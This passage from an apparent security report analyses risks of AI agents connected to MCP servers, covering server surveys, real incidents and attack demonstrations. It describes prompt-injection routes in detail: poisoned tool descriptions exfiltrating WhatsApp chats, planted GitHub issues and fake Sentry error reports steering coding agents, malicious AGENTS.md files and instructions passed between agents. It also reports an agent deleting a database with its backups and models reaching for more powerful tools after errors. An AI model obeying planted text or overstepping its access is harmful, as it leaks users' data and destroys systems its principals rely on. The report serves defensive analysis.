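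The delay is negligible, but the other 19.1% of manifests could break a tool by omitting a permission it needs or leave it with excess reach by granting too much. Developers who replied may also maintain their servers more carefully than those who didn't.

A manifest can't stop an attack that uses only permitted actions or changes only the model's answer, so it wouldn't block a false sepsis guideline. The hospital also couldn't use a manifest to confine the guideline server, because that server runs on another company's machines. Limiting the files and network addresses that the hospital's own records server can reach would help, but the token would still give access to every patient's record.

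Muruaga's gateway, described earlier, is a better guide to how much outside enforcement reduces completed work. It lowered the share of user tasks completed by roughly 9 to 14 percentage points.

### When an agent can see too little

Narrow permissions can also make an agent's work worse without stopping it. In the large organisations that Jarmak describes, code spans many repositories, and no single identity can cross all the access boundaries between them. Neither the agent nor the human reviewer inspects the whole system. An agent might change a function without seeing the code in another repository that relies on it, and break that code even though its own tests pass.

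Similarly, Jarmak points out that if the first step of a code search leaves out a relevant file, every later step has to work without it. A permission that hides the file has the same effect. The agent may not report a problem, because it has no sign that the file exists.

This supports choosing limits by task much more than it supports granting everything. A triage agent that couldn't see a patient's medication might underrate a fever in someone taking drugs that suppress the immune system. Withholding other patients' records would rarely affect that judgement. The agent can also have broad access to information but little power to change or send it, although any private data it can read is still part of the lethal trifecta.

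Limits that openly block an agent create a different problem. After an error, many of the models in these tests looked for a more powerful tool. ToolPrivBench used only temporary faults, so it doesn't show how they would respond to being refused permission. But if a team narrows one tool and leaves an administrator's tool connected, the agent may switch to the administrator's tool. If the team removes both, the agent has to stop and ask. In triage, that leaves a patient waiting, so the hospital would need staff ready to take over.

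### Combining safeguards and planning for recovery

None of these methods covers both direct reach and reach through the agent. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps across the research literature. It reviewed 98 sources and identified 284 attacks, 452 safeguards and 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack. Only 278 of those links (42%) came with a direct test. Few of the tested safeguards earned a "strong" rating, which requires a safeguard to address the attack's core mechanism and leave the attack little chance of success.

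The counts are a reason not to assume that a control proven against one attack will stop a similar one. Truong-Le and colleagues recommend several layers of defence. The counts cover research published up to July 2026, not real deployments, and an untested safeguard may still work.

They classify least privilege, sandboxing and narrow credentials as containment, which limits the effects of an attack that has already succeeded. Correction includes cleaning poisoned memory and undoing a bad software update, while recovery includes revoking access, notifying those affected and keeping the logs that investigators need. The distinction matters because an attacker can plant an instruction long before it takes effect. If the triage agent had saved a planted instruction to long-term memory, revoking the guideline server's access would not remove it.

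Recovery also needs its own permissions. Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass its tests and still depend on credentials that, if compromised, would destroy the recovery path too. Separate credentials for backups would avoid this, but restoring a backup cannot retrieve a record that the agent has already sent to someone else.

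## Surveys of deployed servers: how common the dangerous conditions are

The experiments described so far used tools that researchers had chosen or built. Surveys of the servers that people publish and run measure how many hold risky credentials, lack a login or contain exploitable flaws. Most of these surveys come from companies that sell protection against the problems they count, including Astrix, Noma, Microsoft, Trend Micro and OX Security. Their numbers may still be right, but interpreting them requires knowing what each company counted and how.

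### How the surveys work

A survey usually starts with a list of servers from a public registry or from GitHub, a site where developers share code. Researchers then examine the servers in one or more of these ways:

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the documentation | Which credentials a server asks for | What the code does, and how much access users give those credentials |
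| Scanning the source code | Known patterns of unsafe code | Whether anyone runs the code, and behind what protection |
| Classifying the tools | Which tools could read, change or send data | Limits that the owner has set |
| Probing over the internet | Whether a live server answers strangers | Servers on private networks and users' own machines |
| Monitoring cloud customers | Real configurations | Organisations that don't use the monitoring product |

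Even the public lists are unreliable. Kraishan (*Same Name, Different Server*, 2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 but could get code for only 14,353. More than 2,500 entries pointed to repositories that no longer existed. Padilla (*Exposed by Design*, 2026) searched eleven public sources for live servers in July 2026 and confirmed 640. Of the 464 confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign of hasty deployment, but a test server switched off after a day's work would look the same. Both surveys probably miss internal servers, such as one that holds a hospital's records.

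### Keys behind the server and logins in front of it

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a report for Astrix, used a language model to read the README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories, which explain what a program does and how to set it up. About 30% of the repositories were not real servers. Of the servers, 88% needed credentials. About 53% used static credentials, which keep working until someone changes them, and 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets users delegate access without sharing a password. The model couldn't classify the credentials of another 26.4%, so the share using static credentials could be as high as 79%.

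A static key gives a thief more time, but the key's scope determines how far the thief can reach. A README can't show that scope, because users often choose the permissions when they create a key. Skverer also tried to separate tools that read data from tools that change it, and concluded that this would require examining the code. The survey is therefore better evidence about how long a stolen key stays useful than about blast radius. Astrix released the survey together with a tool for storing keys.

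Of the 414 live servers that Padilla tested, 91.8% had no OAuth. This does not confirm Astrix's 8.5%, because Skverer looked at how a server logs in to the systems behind it, while Padilla looked at how callers log in to the server. A server without OAuth may still check a key, and a public weather service may not need a login. Padilla found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, so at most about 16% of the tested servers had one.

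In May 2026, Microsoft used a narrower definition, in which an "exploitable misconfiguration" is a service that is reachable from the internet and has weak or missing access checks. It reported that 15% of remote MCP servers let callers without a login reach sensitive internal data and operations. Some of these servers gave access to ticketing systems, personnel systems and private code. They acted with their own authority instead of the caller's, so a stranger could use a server's access without having to persuade a model.

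The 15% comes from Microsoft's cloud-monitoring product, which detects real configurations that a scan of public code would miss. But Microsoft doesn't give the number of servers or explain how it selected them, and its customers may not be typical.

According to the same post, the default cloud installation of Mage AI, a program for processing data, exposed a web page where anyone on the internet could run commands without logging in. Those commands had almost complete control over the surrounding system, and attackers were already exploiting the page. Mage AI's developers have since turned authentication on by default.

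### Alerts and confirmed flaws

Kraishan scanned the code of the 14,353 servers for 31 patterns of unsafe code and configuration. The scan raised at least one high-severity alert for 11.1% of the servers. Kraishan then checked 294 alerts by hand. Alerts that a server was passing a caller's token on to another service were correct 79% of the time, but alerts that an attacker could inject commands were correct only 17% of the time, because the danger depends on whether the attacker's text ever reaches a command line.

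Correcting for these errors reduced the share of servers with a high-severity flaw to about 7.6%, and most of those were open to the network without authentication. Kraishan treats the result as a lower bound because the correction removes false alarms but does not account for flaws the scanner missed. One person did all the checking.

Counts shrank even more in *Hunt Them All*, a Trend Micro study by Oliveira and Fiser. They had a language model examine more than 19,000 repositories, and it reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second pass left just over 15,000. Oliveira and Fiser gave a random sample of 2,287 to a different model, which kept 438. They reviewed those by hand and found 93 exploitable, about 4% of the sample. They didn't count missing authentication, the largest item in Kraishan's survey, as a vulnerability, so the 4% and the 7.6% measure different things.

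Oliveira and Fiser then applied the 4% to the 19,000 repositories and estimated that about 770 are vulnerable. But the 4% is a share of alerts, not of repositories. Applying it to the 15,000 alerts gives about 610 vulnerabilities. The number of vulnerable repositories would be lower, because the 93 confirmed cases came from only 68 repositories. The true number could be higher, since the checking model may have rejected some real flaws.

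By contrast, Securin's *MCP Servers Risk Assessment* reports that 70% of scanned servers let attackers run commands. If its alerts were correct only as often as Kraishan's command-injection alerts, the share would be closer to 12%. Securin's scanner may be more accurate, but the 70% figure isn't very useful without a measured error rate.

Openly poisoned tools seem to have been rare in 2025. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) found 833 vulnerable servers across four registries but only 18 with suspicious tool descriptions or other metadata, and most of those were demonstrations.

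However, the official registry would give little warning if a server later became malicious. Kraishan found that, of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 4.2% had moved their remote address to a different host. Many of these changes may be routine, such as a clearer description or a new hosting company. The registry also doesn't record tool descriptions, so it would not show the change that started the attack in Microsoft's invoice scenario.

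### Tools that become dangerous together

Noma, another security company, studied what hundreds of popular servers and skills can do instead of searching them for flaws. According to Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You're Not Governing* (2026), 76% of servers in organisations had high-risk capabilities and 60% could change data. One in four popular servers could run arbitrary code. People often install a server for these abilities. The fictional triage agent's scheduling server would be among the 60%, because booking an appointment changes data. The percentages help an engineer judge how much harm a compromise could do, but not how likely one is.

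Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution risk* reports that, in the same study, half of the servers that can communicate externally also take in untrusted content and have access to sensitive data, so each of them supplies all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) classified 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers by their descriptions, then tested those that looked risky in a real application. About 9% of the servers could bring in outside text, 11% could read private data, and 7% could send data out. At least one of these abilities was present in 27.2% of servers and 8.7% of tools. Only two servers had all three, about 2% of those that could send data out, compared with half in Noma's survey.

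Part of the gap probably comes from the testing. Zhao and colleagues marked 5,666 tools as potentially risky based on descriptions alone, and could confirm only 1,062 of them. Some of the others may be harmless, but about 30% of the servers needed accounts or tokens that the researchers couldn't obtain. Those servers connect to outside services that may well hold private data, so the count of two is probably too low.

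Even if it were right, it would be little comfort, because people install several servers at once. Three servers picked at random from the 1,360 would have only about a 1% chance of supplying the full trifecta between them, and ten would have about a 21% chance. But people don't choose servers at random, and an ordinary set of email, file and web search servers has all three abilities.

To test whether such combinations work in practice, Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of popular tools, nine of which crossed between servers. They planted instructions in outside content and ran each chain ten times in the coding application Cursor, with approval prompts switched off. Nine of the ten chains leaked private data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never succeeded required the agent to publish someone's work plans as the name of a music collection. In a separate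 test of one chain, the attack never succeeded against GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 but usually succeeded against DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### The dispute over the official software kits

In April 2026 OX Security published a finding about the software kits developers use to build MCP applications. To start a server on the same machine, an application gives the kit a command, and the kit runs it. This is harmless if the machine's owner chose the command, but OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes applications in which an outsider could choose it.

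GPT Researcher let users enter their own server settings. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* reports that any command entered there ran on the application's machine, even if no MCP server started. OX Security ran commands on six live platforms this way. In the coding tool Windsurf, an attacker could run commands by planting text, without any action by the user. An attacker who can run commands can reach everything the application can reach directly.

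OX Security estimates that the problem affects software with more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers, and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Its announcement doesn't explain how it arrived at the 200,000, which can't be derived from download counts because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover*, a summary from the same company, changes "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances" to "200K+ exposed servers". Yet Censys, a company that scans the internet, had found only about 21,000 publicly accessible MCP endpoints by May 2026, according to Padilla. If the 200,000 instances exist, most can't be open to the internet, and it's unclear how many let an outsider choose the command.

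Anthropic called the behaviour expected. In a statement quoted by ITPro, it said this was not a valid vulnerability because an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That reasoning makes sense for a coding assistant that asks its user to approve changes to its settings, but not for GPT Researcher, where the person entering the command may not own the machine that runs it, or for Windsurf, where OX needed no user interaction. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with these local connections, but still held developers responsible for securing their own code.

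OX replied that tens of thousands of developers, most of whom aren't security engineers, can't each be expected to discover and fix the problem. It wants the official kits to run only commands declared in advance or on an approved list, which would protect many applications at once. An approved list may be harder to get right than OX suggests. OX's own table of vulnerabilities includes Upsonic, an application whose approved list attackers could bypass by adding arguments to a permitted command. OX still has the better argument about defaults, because fewer developers would make the same mistake with a safer kit, but its estimate of 200,000 is much weaker.

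### Why these counts are not probabilities of compromise

*Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, written by Yosef for the security company Pynt, rated 9% of single servers as high-risk and estimated that the share rises to 52% for combinations of three servers and 92% for combinations of ten. According to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, a high-risk server accepts input that nobody can fully verify and can also do something powerful, such as run code or call another service. VentureBeat's headline, *MCP stacks have a 92% exploit probability*, presented the 92% as the chance of an exploit, but it is the estimated share of ten-server combinations that have risky traits.

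None of these surveys measured what share of flawed servers attackers exploit, so we can't use them to calculate how likely a server is to be compromised. A flaw leads to a compromise only if someone is running the server and an attacker reaches it, finds the flaw and uses it before anyone fixes it. Kraishan's corrected figure is that 7.6% of servers have a serious flaw. If attackers exploited one in ten of those within a year, a randomly chosen server would have a 0.76% chance of being compromised in that time. If they exploited half, the chance would be 3.8%.

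The answer could also be higher than 7.6%, because a server with flawless code is still vulnerable if someone steals its publisher's account or the publisher turns hostile. The triage hospital therefore can't use a survey to confirm or reject its 10% figure for the guideline server.

It is also hard to judge a particular server from an average, and knowing its popularity doesn't help much. Kraishan found that popular servers were only slightly less likely to have a high-severity alert than obscure ones with similar code size and age. Servers that had silently changed their description or destination had about three times the odds of such an alert, but this doesn't show that the changes caused the flaws.

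The surveys also don't show which servers are likely to be compromised together. If two of the hospital's servers use the same software kit, one flaw could let an attacker into both, and the 16.2% chance of at least one compromise in a year would no longer hold.

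## Incident reports and public demonstrations

Individual cases show how far a compromise spread and what stopped it, which a survey counting flawed servers cannot. Some published cases are real incidents, and others are demonstrations, in which researchers stage an attack to prove that a path exists. In the real incidents below, the harm mostly came from what the compromised component could reach directly. Almost every case in which a component reached other systems through the agent is a demonstration.

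### A mail server that copied its users' email

Postmark is a commercial service that sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025, postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through it, began sending its developer a blind copy of every message. The security company Koi, which discovered the change, called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. Fifteen earlier versions had worked normally before version 1.0.16 added the single line of code that copied the messages. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a separate record in the public vulnerability database OSV, confirms that the package turned malicious in that version.

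According to Koi, the developer had copied the code from Postmark's repository and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Postmark said that it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm, and that its service was unaffected.

The package could directly reach all outgoing mail, including invoices and password resets. A reset link can open another account, so a complete list of reachable assets would have included those accounts as well as email. The package also ran with the same privileges as the assistant that used it, so it could have done more than its developer chose to do.

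The agent called the tool as usual and the tool sent the message, so nobody had to manipulate the model. Even a model that never follows planted instructions would have sent the copies, including anything from other tools that the agent had put in an email.

A graph drawn before release would have shown the path from the package to the outgoing mail, but a control that blocks this path is harder to find. An AgentBound-style manifest that allowed the package to contact only Postmark would probably have failed, because Postmark delivers a blind copy like any other email. A list of permitted recipients, enforced outside the package, would have worked for an agent that writes only to known people. Staying on a reviewed version until someone had read the next one would also have worked.

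Reviewing updates doesn't protect against a server that is malicious from the start. In a 2026 study by OX Security, 82% of the flagged servers were already malicious in the first version observed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*.

Koi guessed that the developer of the malicious postmark-mcp package received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, counted each of those 300 as an organisation, and assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads before the package's removal at just over 1,643. A steady 1,500 a week would have passed that total in about eight days, and some downloads may have been repeats or earlier, harmless versions, so there is little basis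 for the figure of 300 organisations.

The vulnerability database listed the package nine days after the malicious version appeared. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. That prevented new installations, but existing copies would keep forwarding mail until their owners removed them.

### Servers that many customers share

Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, also hosts many of them, building and running them from code that developers submit. In June 2025, researchers at the security company GitGuardian found that a submitted settings file could make the build process include files from outside the developer's code. One of those files contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud provider that runs Smithery's servers.

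Smithery's build machine needed the token only to store finished server images. But the token also let its holder run commands on any machine in Smithery's Fly.io account, which contained 3,243 applications. Most were hosted MCP servers, and some belonged to Smithery's own infrastructure. The researchers ran a harmless command on one machine to confirm they had full administrator rights. They also recorded the traffic arriving at a hosted server and found a client's API key in it.

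All of this was direct reach, through a chain of credentials from the build machine to the servers and then to the keys customers sent them. GitGuardian thinks an attacker could have collected secrets for hundreds of services from thousands of customers. An attacker could also have used the hosted servers to send text of their choosing to customers' agents, though the researchers demonstrated only the theft of a key.

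GitGuardian reported the flaw to Smithery on 13 June. Smithery replaced the token on 14 June and finished the repair on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

A token with narrower permissions would have removed most of the attacker's reach, even with the build process unfixed. The token might still have been useful to an attacker, because someone who can replace a stored image may be able to change what a server runs the next time it starts. Fly.io uses the same type of credential for storing images and controlling machines, which makes it easy to grant both permissions by accident.

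Smithery could have found this path on a graph, but only if it had recorded what the token permitted. A graph based on the token's purpose would have shown one arrow, to the image store. Smithery's customers couldn't see the token, but they could have drawn the hosting company as a node with an arrow to every server it ran for them. The graph would then have shown that those servers could all be compromised together.

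GitGuardian compares the risk to a 2025 attack on the software company Salesloft, in which attackers abused the OAuth credentials that Salesloft stored for its customers. OAuth can limit what a stolen credential permits, but it didn't prevent that attack.

Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 and discovered on 4 June that a bug could expose one organisation's data to users in another. UpGuard (2025) quotes Asana's notice to customers, which says the problem did not result from a hack. There was no sign that anyone had viewed another customer's data.

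Asana said the bug affected about 1,000 of its more than 130,000 customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. That is less than 1%. But Asana notified every organisation with at least one user of the MCP server, so the bug may have affected nearly all the customers who had tried the feature.

Customers had to opt in to Asana's MCP server, and the exposure was limited to the types of project data that an MCP user's permissions covered. The exposure didn't require anyone to steer an agent, but an agent that had fetched another company's tasks might have copied them into a summary or passed them to another tool. Asana asked customers to review what they had obtained through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs, but it couldn't retrieve those copies itself.

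Asana took the server offline and later required each customer to reconnect manually. Its status updates, as copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), described the 5 June outage as maintenance and first mentioned a bug on 16 June, the day Asana notified customers. For those 11 days, a customer relying on the status page would have had no reason to check for exposed data.

A customer's own graph probably wouldn't have revealed this problem. It would have shown the customer's agent reaching the customer's projects, but not the path from a stranger's agent, which existed only because of the bug. If Asana had started a search from its own server, the search would have reached every customer's data but missed the faulty check. Lyons, writing for The Register, noted that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error. Logging in as one customer and requesting another's data is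 a more direct way to look for such errors.

### Trusted tools under an attacker's direction

*WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, April 2025) demonstrated that a server with almost no direct reach can still have reach through the agent. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a hostile server that offered a fact of the day and had no access to WhatsApp. The hostile server presented a harmless description until the user had approved it, then switched to a poisoned one the second time it started.

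The new description made the agent send the user's WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number instead of the intended recipient, with the user's chat history attached. The agent never had to call the hostile server.

In Microsoft's invoice scenario, the stolen data went to the hostile server. Here it left through WhatsApp as an ordinary message, so WhatsApp's encryption didn't protect it. Running the hostile server in a sandbox wouldn't have helped either, because the attack relied only on the server's description.

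The user still had to approve the message and could have stopped the theft by refusing. But the approval window showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The user had to scroll right to see that the message also contained the chat history.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed the hostile server and planted the instruction in a WhatsApp message to the user. They had to adapt the text and found this route slightly harder, possibly because models give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions. The agent still leaked information about the user's contacts. The demonstration shows that both attacks can work, but the researchers don't say how many attempts either took, so the success rates are unknown.

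A month later, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) described an attack in which every component worked as designed. GitHub lets anyone file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers planted an instruction in an issue and asked an agent running Claude Opus 4 to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the account owner's private repositories and published some of their contents in a proposed code change that anyone could see. The leak included the names of private projects, a plan to move to South America and a salary.

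The agent could read the private repositories because the GitHub server works with the user's account, according to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*. Willison identified all three parts of the lethal trifecta in this one server in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. A team could have found the problem before release by asking who can write to the repositories, what else the account can read, and where the agent can publish.

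Approval prompts were the main obstacle to the attack, but Invariant Labs notes that many users turn them off by choosing "always allow". A token restricted to the public repository would have been more reliable, because it would have blocked the leak even if the model had followed all the planted instructions.

Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, argues that fixed tokens can be too rigid and suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session. This rule would have stopped the GitHub attack, but it would also block legitimate work that spans repositories, which Jarmak describes as normal in large organisations.

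### Planted text in coding tools

Coding agents can often run commands, so an attacker who steers one may gain control of the developer's machine. In June 2026, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* described how to do this through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and applications. Websites that use Sentry include a public key in their code so that visitors' browsers can send reports. Anyone can copy the key and submit a false report.

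Tenet's researchers submitted an error report containing a command that looked like Sentry's advice for fixing the error. When a developer asked an agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent read the report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the command with the developer's privileges.

The public key could only submit reports, so a credential audit would probably not have flagged it. But through the agent, the sender of a report could reach cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, those credentials could in turn give access to the systems that build and run the company's software.

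CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reports that the tests compromised several Fortune 500 companies. Tenet calls them controlled tests, but also claims confirmed execution by agents at real organisations, from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. This makes the case a demonstration that extended to live systems, with no reported theft by criminals. Tenet also counted 2,388 exposed organisations, whose public keys would let a stranger submit false errors, but these organisations may not have agents that would act on them.

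Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one specific string. Sentry's position is reasonable, because an error-tracking service has to accept text from strangers and can't predict which sentences a model will treat as instructions. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data didn't work either.

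Tenet concludes that the only remaining chance to stop the attack is when the agent decides to act. But a company can also limit the damage in advance by running the agent in an isolated environment without valuable credentials. On a graph, this removes the arrows from the agent to those credentials but keeps the arrow for text from Sentry to the agent. A graph would have shown the whole attack path only if it included the strangers who can send text to Sentry, and a list of the agent's components might omit them.

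The security firm Forever Security says it found a real attack through a coding agent, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. The firm says a customer's Downloads folder held a malicious file called AGENTS.md, a name that coding agents recognise as a source of standing instructions. The file contained instructions to install malware and send out session tokens, which can give access to accounts without a password.

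Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. The firm couldn't establish how the file arrived but suspects a compromised website placed it there through the browser. It later reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The evidence for the original attack is one company's account of one unnamed customer, so it is much weaker than the evidence for the Postmark theft.

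A graph would have shown this path only if someone had included the Downloads folder as a source of text. Li and colleagues leave shared files out of their analysis of agent skills, and an engineer could easily do the same. Users can prevent this by not starting an agent in that folder.

### Instructions that pass between agents

In 2026 Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, demonstrated attacks in which one agent passes a planted instruction to another. He tested systems connected to Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the security company Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government. All six organizations acknowledged vulnerabilities, according to the French-language article *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*.

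The first agent is often a minor one, such as a translator or a data-analysis tool, with weak filters or none. It reads the attacker's planted text and passes it to a second agent as an ordinary task. The second agent trusts the first because both are internal, so it may carry out a request that it would have refused from an outsider. In some cases, it sends a request to a service on the company's private network that the attacker couldn't contact directly.

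Mohiuddin calls this "protocol pivoting", because the instruction enters through one communication system and exploits the trust in another. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* reports that Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec considers the technique essentially a form of prompt injection. Vervier seems right about the mechanism, but Mohiuddin's term is useful because it draws attention to the messages between agents, which may go unchecked when each system monitors only its own entry point.

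The flaws also differed in severity. The one at Rapid7 scored 2.7 out of 10, and the company fixed it in September. A flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases scored 8. The Toolbox could follow a redirect to an internal address without properly checking the destination. Google added lists of permitted address ranges and blocked unsafe destinations, which protects the internal network even if an agent still acts on the planted message.

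To find these paths before release, a company would have needed a graph showing where text passes from one agent to another, like the persuasion layer in Nagaraj and Lee's model. A graph of network connections alone would have missed the step from one agent to the next, though it might have revealed Google's flaw if someone had checked which internal addresses the program could contact.

### A database deleted along with its backups

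Jarmak's discussion of blast radius stems from an incident in which an agent deleted a production database with no attacker involved. The agent's credentials also covered the backups. She concludes that the database and the backups were in one "failure domain", a group of things that a single fault can destroy together.

All of the reach was direct. A graph would have shown the danger if it included the backups as a separate node. If the engineer had instead just noted on the database's node that backups existed, the graph would have made the system look safer than it was.

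This case also shows a weakness in adding up harm weights. Suppose a company gives the temporary loss of a database a weight of 20 and the loss of its backups a weight of 5. An agent that can delete both then scores 25, even though losing both might deserve a weight of 100. The company can correct this by adding a third asset, permanent loss of the data, with a weight of 75 that counts only for a component that can delete both. This works like an AND node in an attack tree, and the score then reflects the value of separate backup credentials.

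### What published cases leave out

| Case | What failed | Direct reach | Reach through the agent | What limited the damage | Would a graph have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postmark package (real incident) | A package that turned hostile | Outgoing mail | None needed | Discovery within about nine days | Yes |
| Smithery (real flaw, no known attack) | Build process and an over-privileged token | 3,243 applications and the keys sent to them | Possible but not demonstrated | Repair within two days of the report | Yes, if it recorded the token's actual permissions |
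| Asana (real flaw, no known misuse) | Separation between customers | Other customers' project data | None needed | User permissions and a shutdown | Probably not on a customer's graph |
| WhatsApp (demonstration) | A hostile server, or just a message | No WhatsApp data | Chat history and contacts | Only an approval step that was easy to deceive | Yes, with text arrows |
| GitHub (demonstration) | No component; a planted issue | Public issues | Private repositories | Only approval prompts | Yes |
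| Sentry (demonstration, including live systems) | No component; a planted error report | Error reports | Keys on the developer's machine | Researchers ran it as a test | Yes, if it included outside senders |
| Downloads folder (claimed real attack) | A planted instruction file | None | Malware installation and session tokens (attempted) | A security firm intervened | Only if it included the folder |
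| Agent to agent (demonstrations) | Trust between internal agents | The first agent's own tools | Services on private networks | Repairs, at least at Google and Rapid7 | Yes, with text arrows between agents |
| Deleted database (real incident) | An over-privileged agent | Database and backups | None needed | Backups had no separate protection | Yes, with backups as a separate node |

The published cases can't show how often a control works, because companies rarely report incidents that a control stopped or kept small. For example, the table has no case in which a planted instruction failed because a token's permissions were too narrow, or in which a separate backup reversed a careless deletion in ten minutes.

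Most of the discoverers, like the survey companies, sell protection against these attacks, so they have a reason to choose striking examples. Companies that suffer incidents have a reason to play them down. When a company reports no evidence of misuse, the reliability of that finding depends on what its logs recorded and how thoroughly someone searched them. A theft that looks like an ordinary WhatsApp message might never be counted.

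SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored column from 2026, acknowledges that even the best-known cases of attackers reaching other systems through an agent are mostly research demonstrations. It also cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious prompt injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. The increase suggests that attackers are trying the technique, but it doesn't show how many agents read the injected text or followed it.

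The last column of the table benefits from hindsight. If a graph shows that every tool an agent has can reach every asset, any attack through the agent will look predictable, and so will many that nobody has attempted. A fairer test would be to draw the graphs for a group of agents before release, record which paths the engineers considered most urgent, and later compare those choices with what went wrong.

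## Deciding what to fix before release

A team about to release an agent usually knows of more problems than it has time to fix, so it has to prioritize them. Most security teams start from published scores for individual software flaws. Those scores help, but they leave out what an attacker could reach from each flaw in the team's own system.

### Severity, exploitation and reach

CVSS, the standard behind the healthcare attack-tree scores, rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Scores of 9.0 and above are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, and those below 4.0 low. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, quotes a warning from FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS, that the standard "should not be used alone to assess risk".

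The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The estimates change, so AUSCERT (2024), an Australian cyber security organisation, recommends using a recent one. The US cyber security agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers have already exploited.

None of these measures describes a particular deployment. Rig Security, which proposes its own combined score, points out that a flaw rated 9.8 matters much less on an isolated test machine than on a payment gateway. EPSS gives an average likelihood of exploitation, and CISA's list shows that attackers have used a flaw somewhere, but not whether they can reach it in a given deployment.

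An EPSS figure also can't replace the probabilities in the triage example. An EPSS of 50% means an even chance that someone, somewhere, will try to exploit the flaw within a month. The hospital needs the chance that an attacker will compromise one of its own servers within a year by any route, including routes that involve no published flaw.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes software security guidance, has tried to adapt CVSS to agents. An assessor rates ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, tools and long-term memory, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The formula then closes part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

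Score = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of ratings ÷ 10) × T] × M

T is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if neither does. M is 1 with weak safeguards and falls to 0.67 with strong, tested ones.

Suppose the triage agent's records server has a flaw rated 9.1 and its guideline server has one rated 5.5. If the ten ratings add up to 6, T is 0.97 and M is 1, the scores become 9.6 and 8.1. The records flaw still comes first. When both flaws have the same ratings, T and M, the order can't change, because the formula moves each score the same fraction of the way to 10. It can change only if the assessor gives the guideline flaw a higher CVSS score. CVSS version 4.0 allows this because it has separate fields for harm to other systems, which OWASP advises assessors to fill in according to everything the compromised agent can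 reach.

OWASP also warns against averaging the scores or ranking flaws by decimals within a severity band. Its first four worked examples score 9.9, 9.7, 9.4 and 10.0, so by its own rule they are equally urgent. This warning is hard to reconcile with a formula that adds and multiplies scores.

OWASP's advice on choosing a fix is more useful. It recommends restricting the agent's tools, memory or autonomy when a minor flaw gets a high score mainly because of the agent's features. A complete patch would remove that flaw, so OWASP goes too far in adding that patching alone would not materially reduce the risk. But the next flaw in the same component would give an attacker access to the same powerful agent.

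### Tools that trace what a flaw can reach

agent-bom is an open-source scanner that starts from a known flaw in a software package. It finds the MCP servers that depend on the package, the agents connected to those servers, and the credentials and tools within reach. In an example from its documentation, a critical flaw in a database package affects a server that runs with full administrator rights. The server is connected to the coding tool Cursor. The scanner lists three exposed credentials, including a cloud key, and four tools at risk, one of which can run commands. It then names the version of the package that fixes the flaw.

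agent-bom's *Blast Radius* describes a score from 0 to 10 that combines six inputs: the CVSS score, the EPSS probability, CISA's list, the number of affected agents, the number of exposed credentials and the scope of the tools. It gives no weights for them. The scanner also takes the type of flaw into account, so it doesn't report exposed credentials for a flaw that can only crash a server. A separate graph search shows how a compromised server could reach others through the agents they share.

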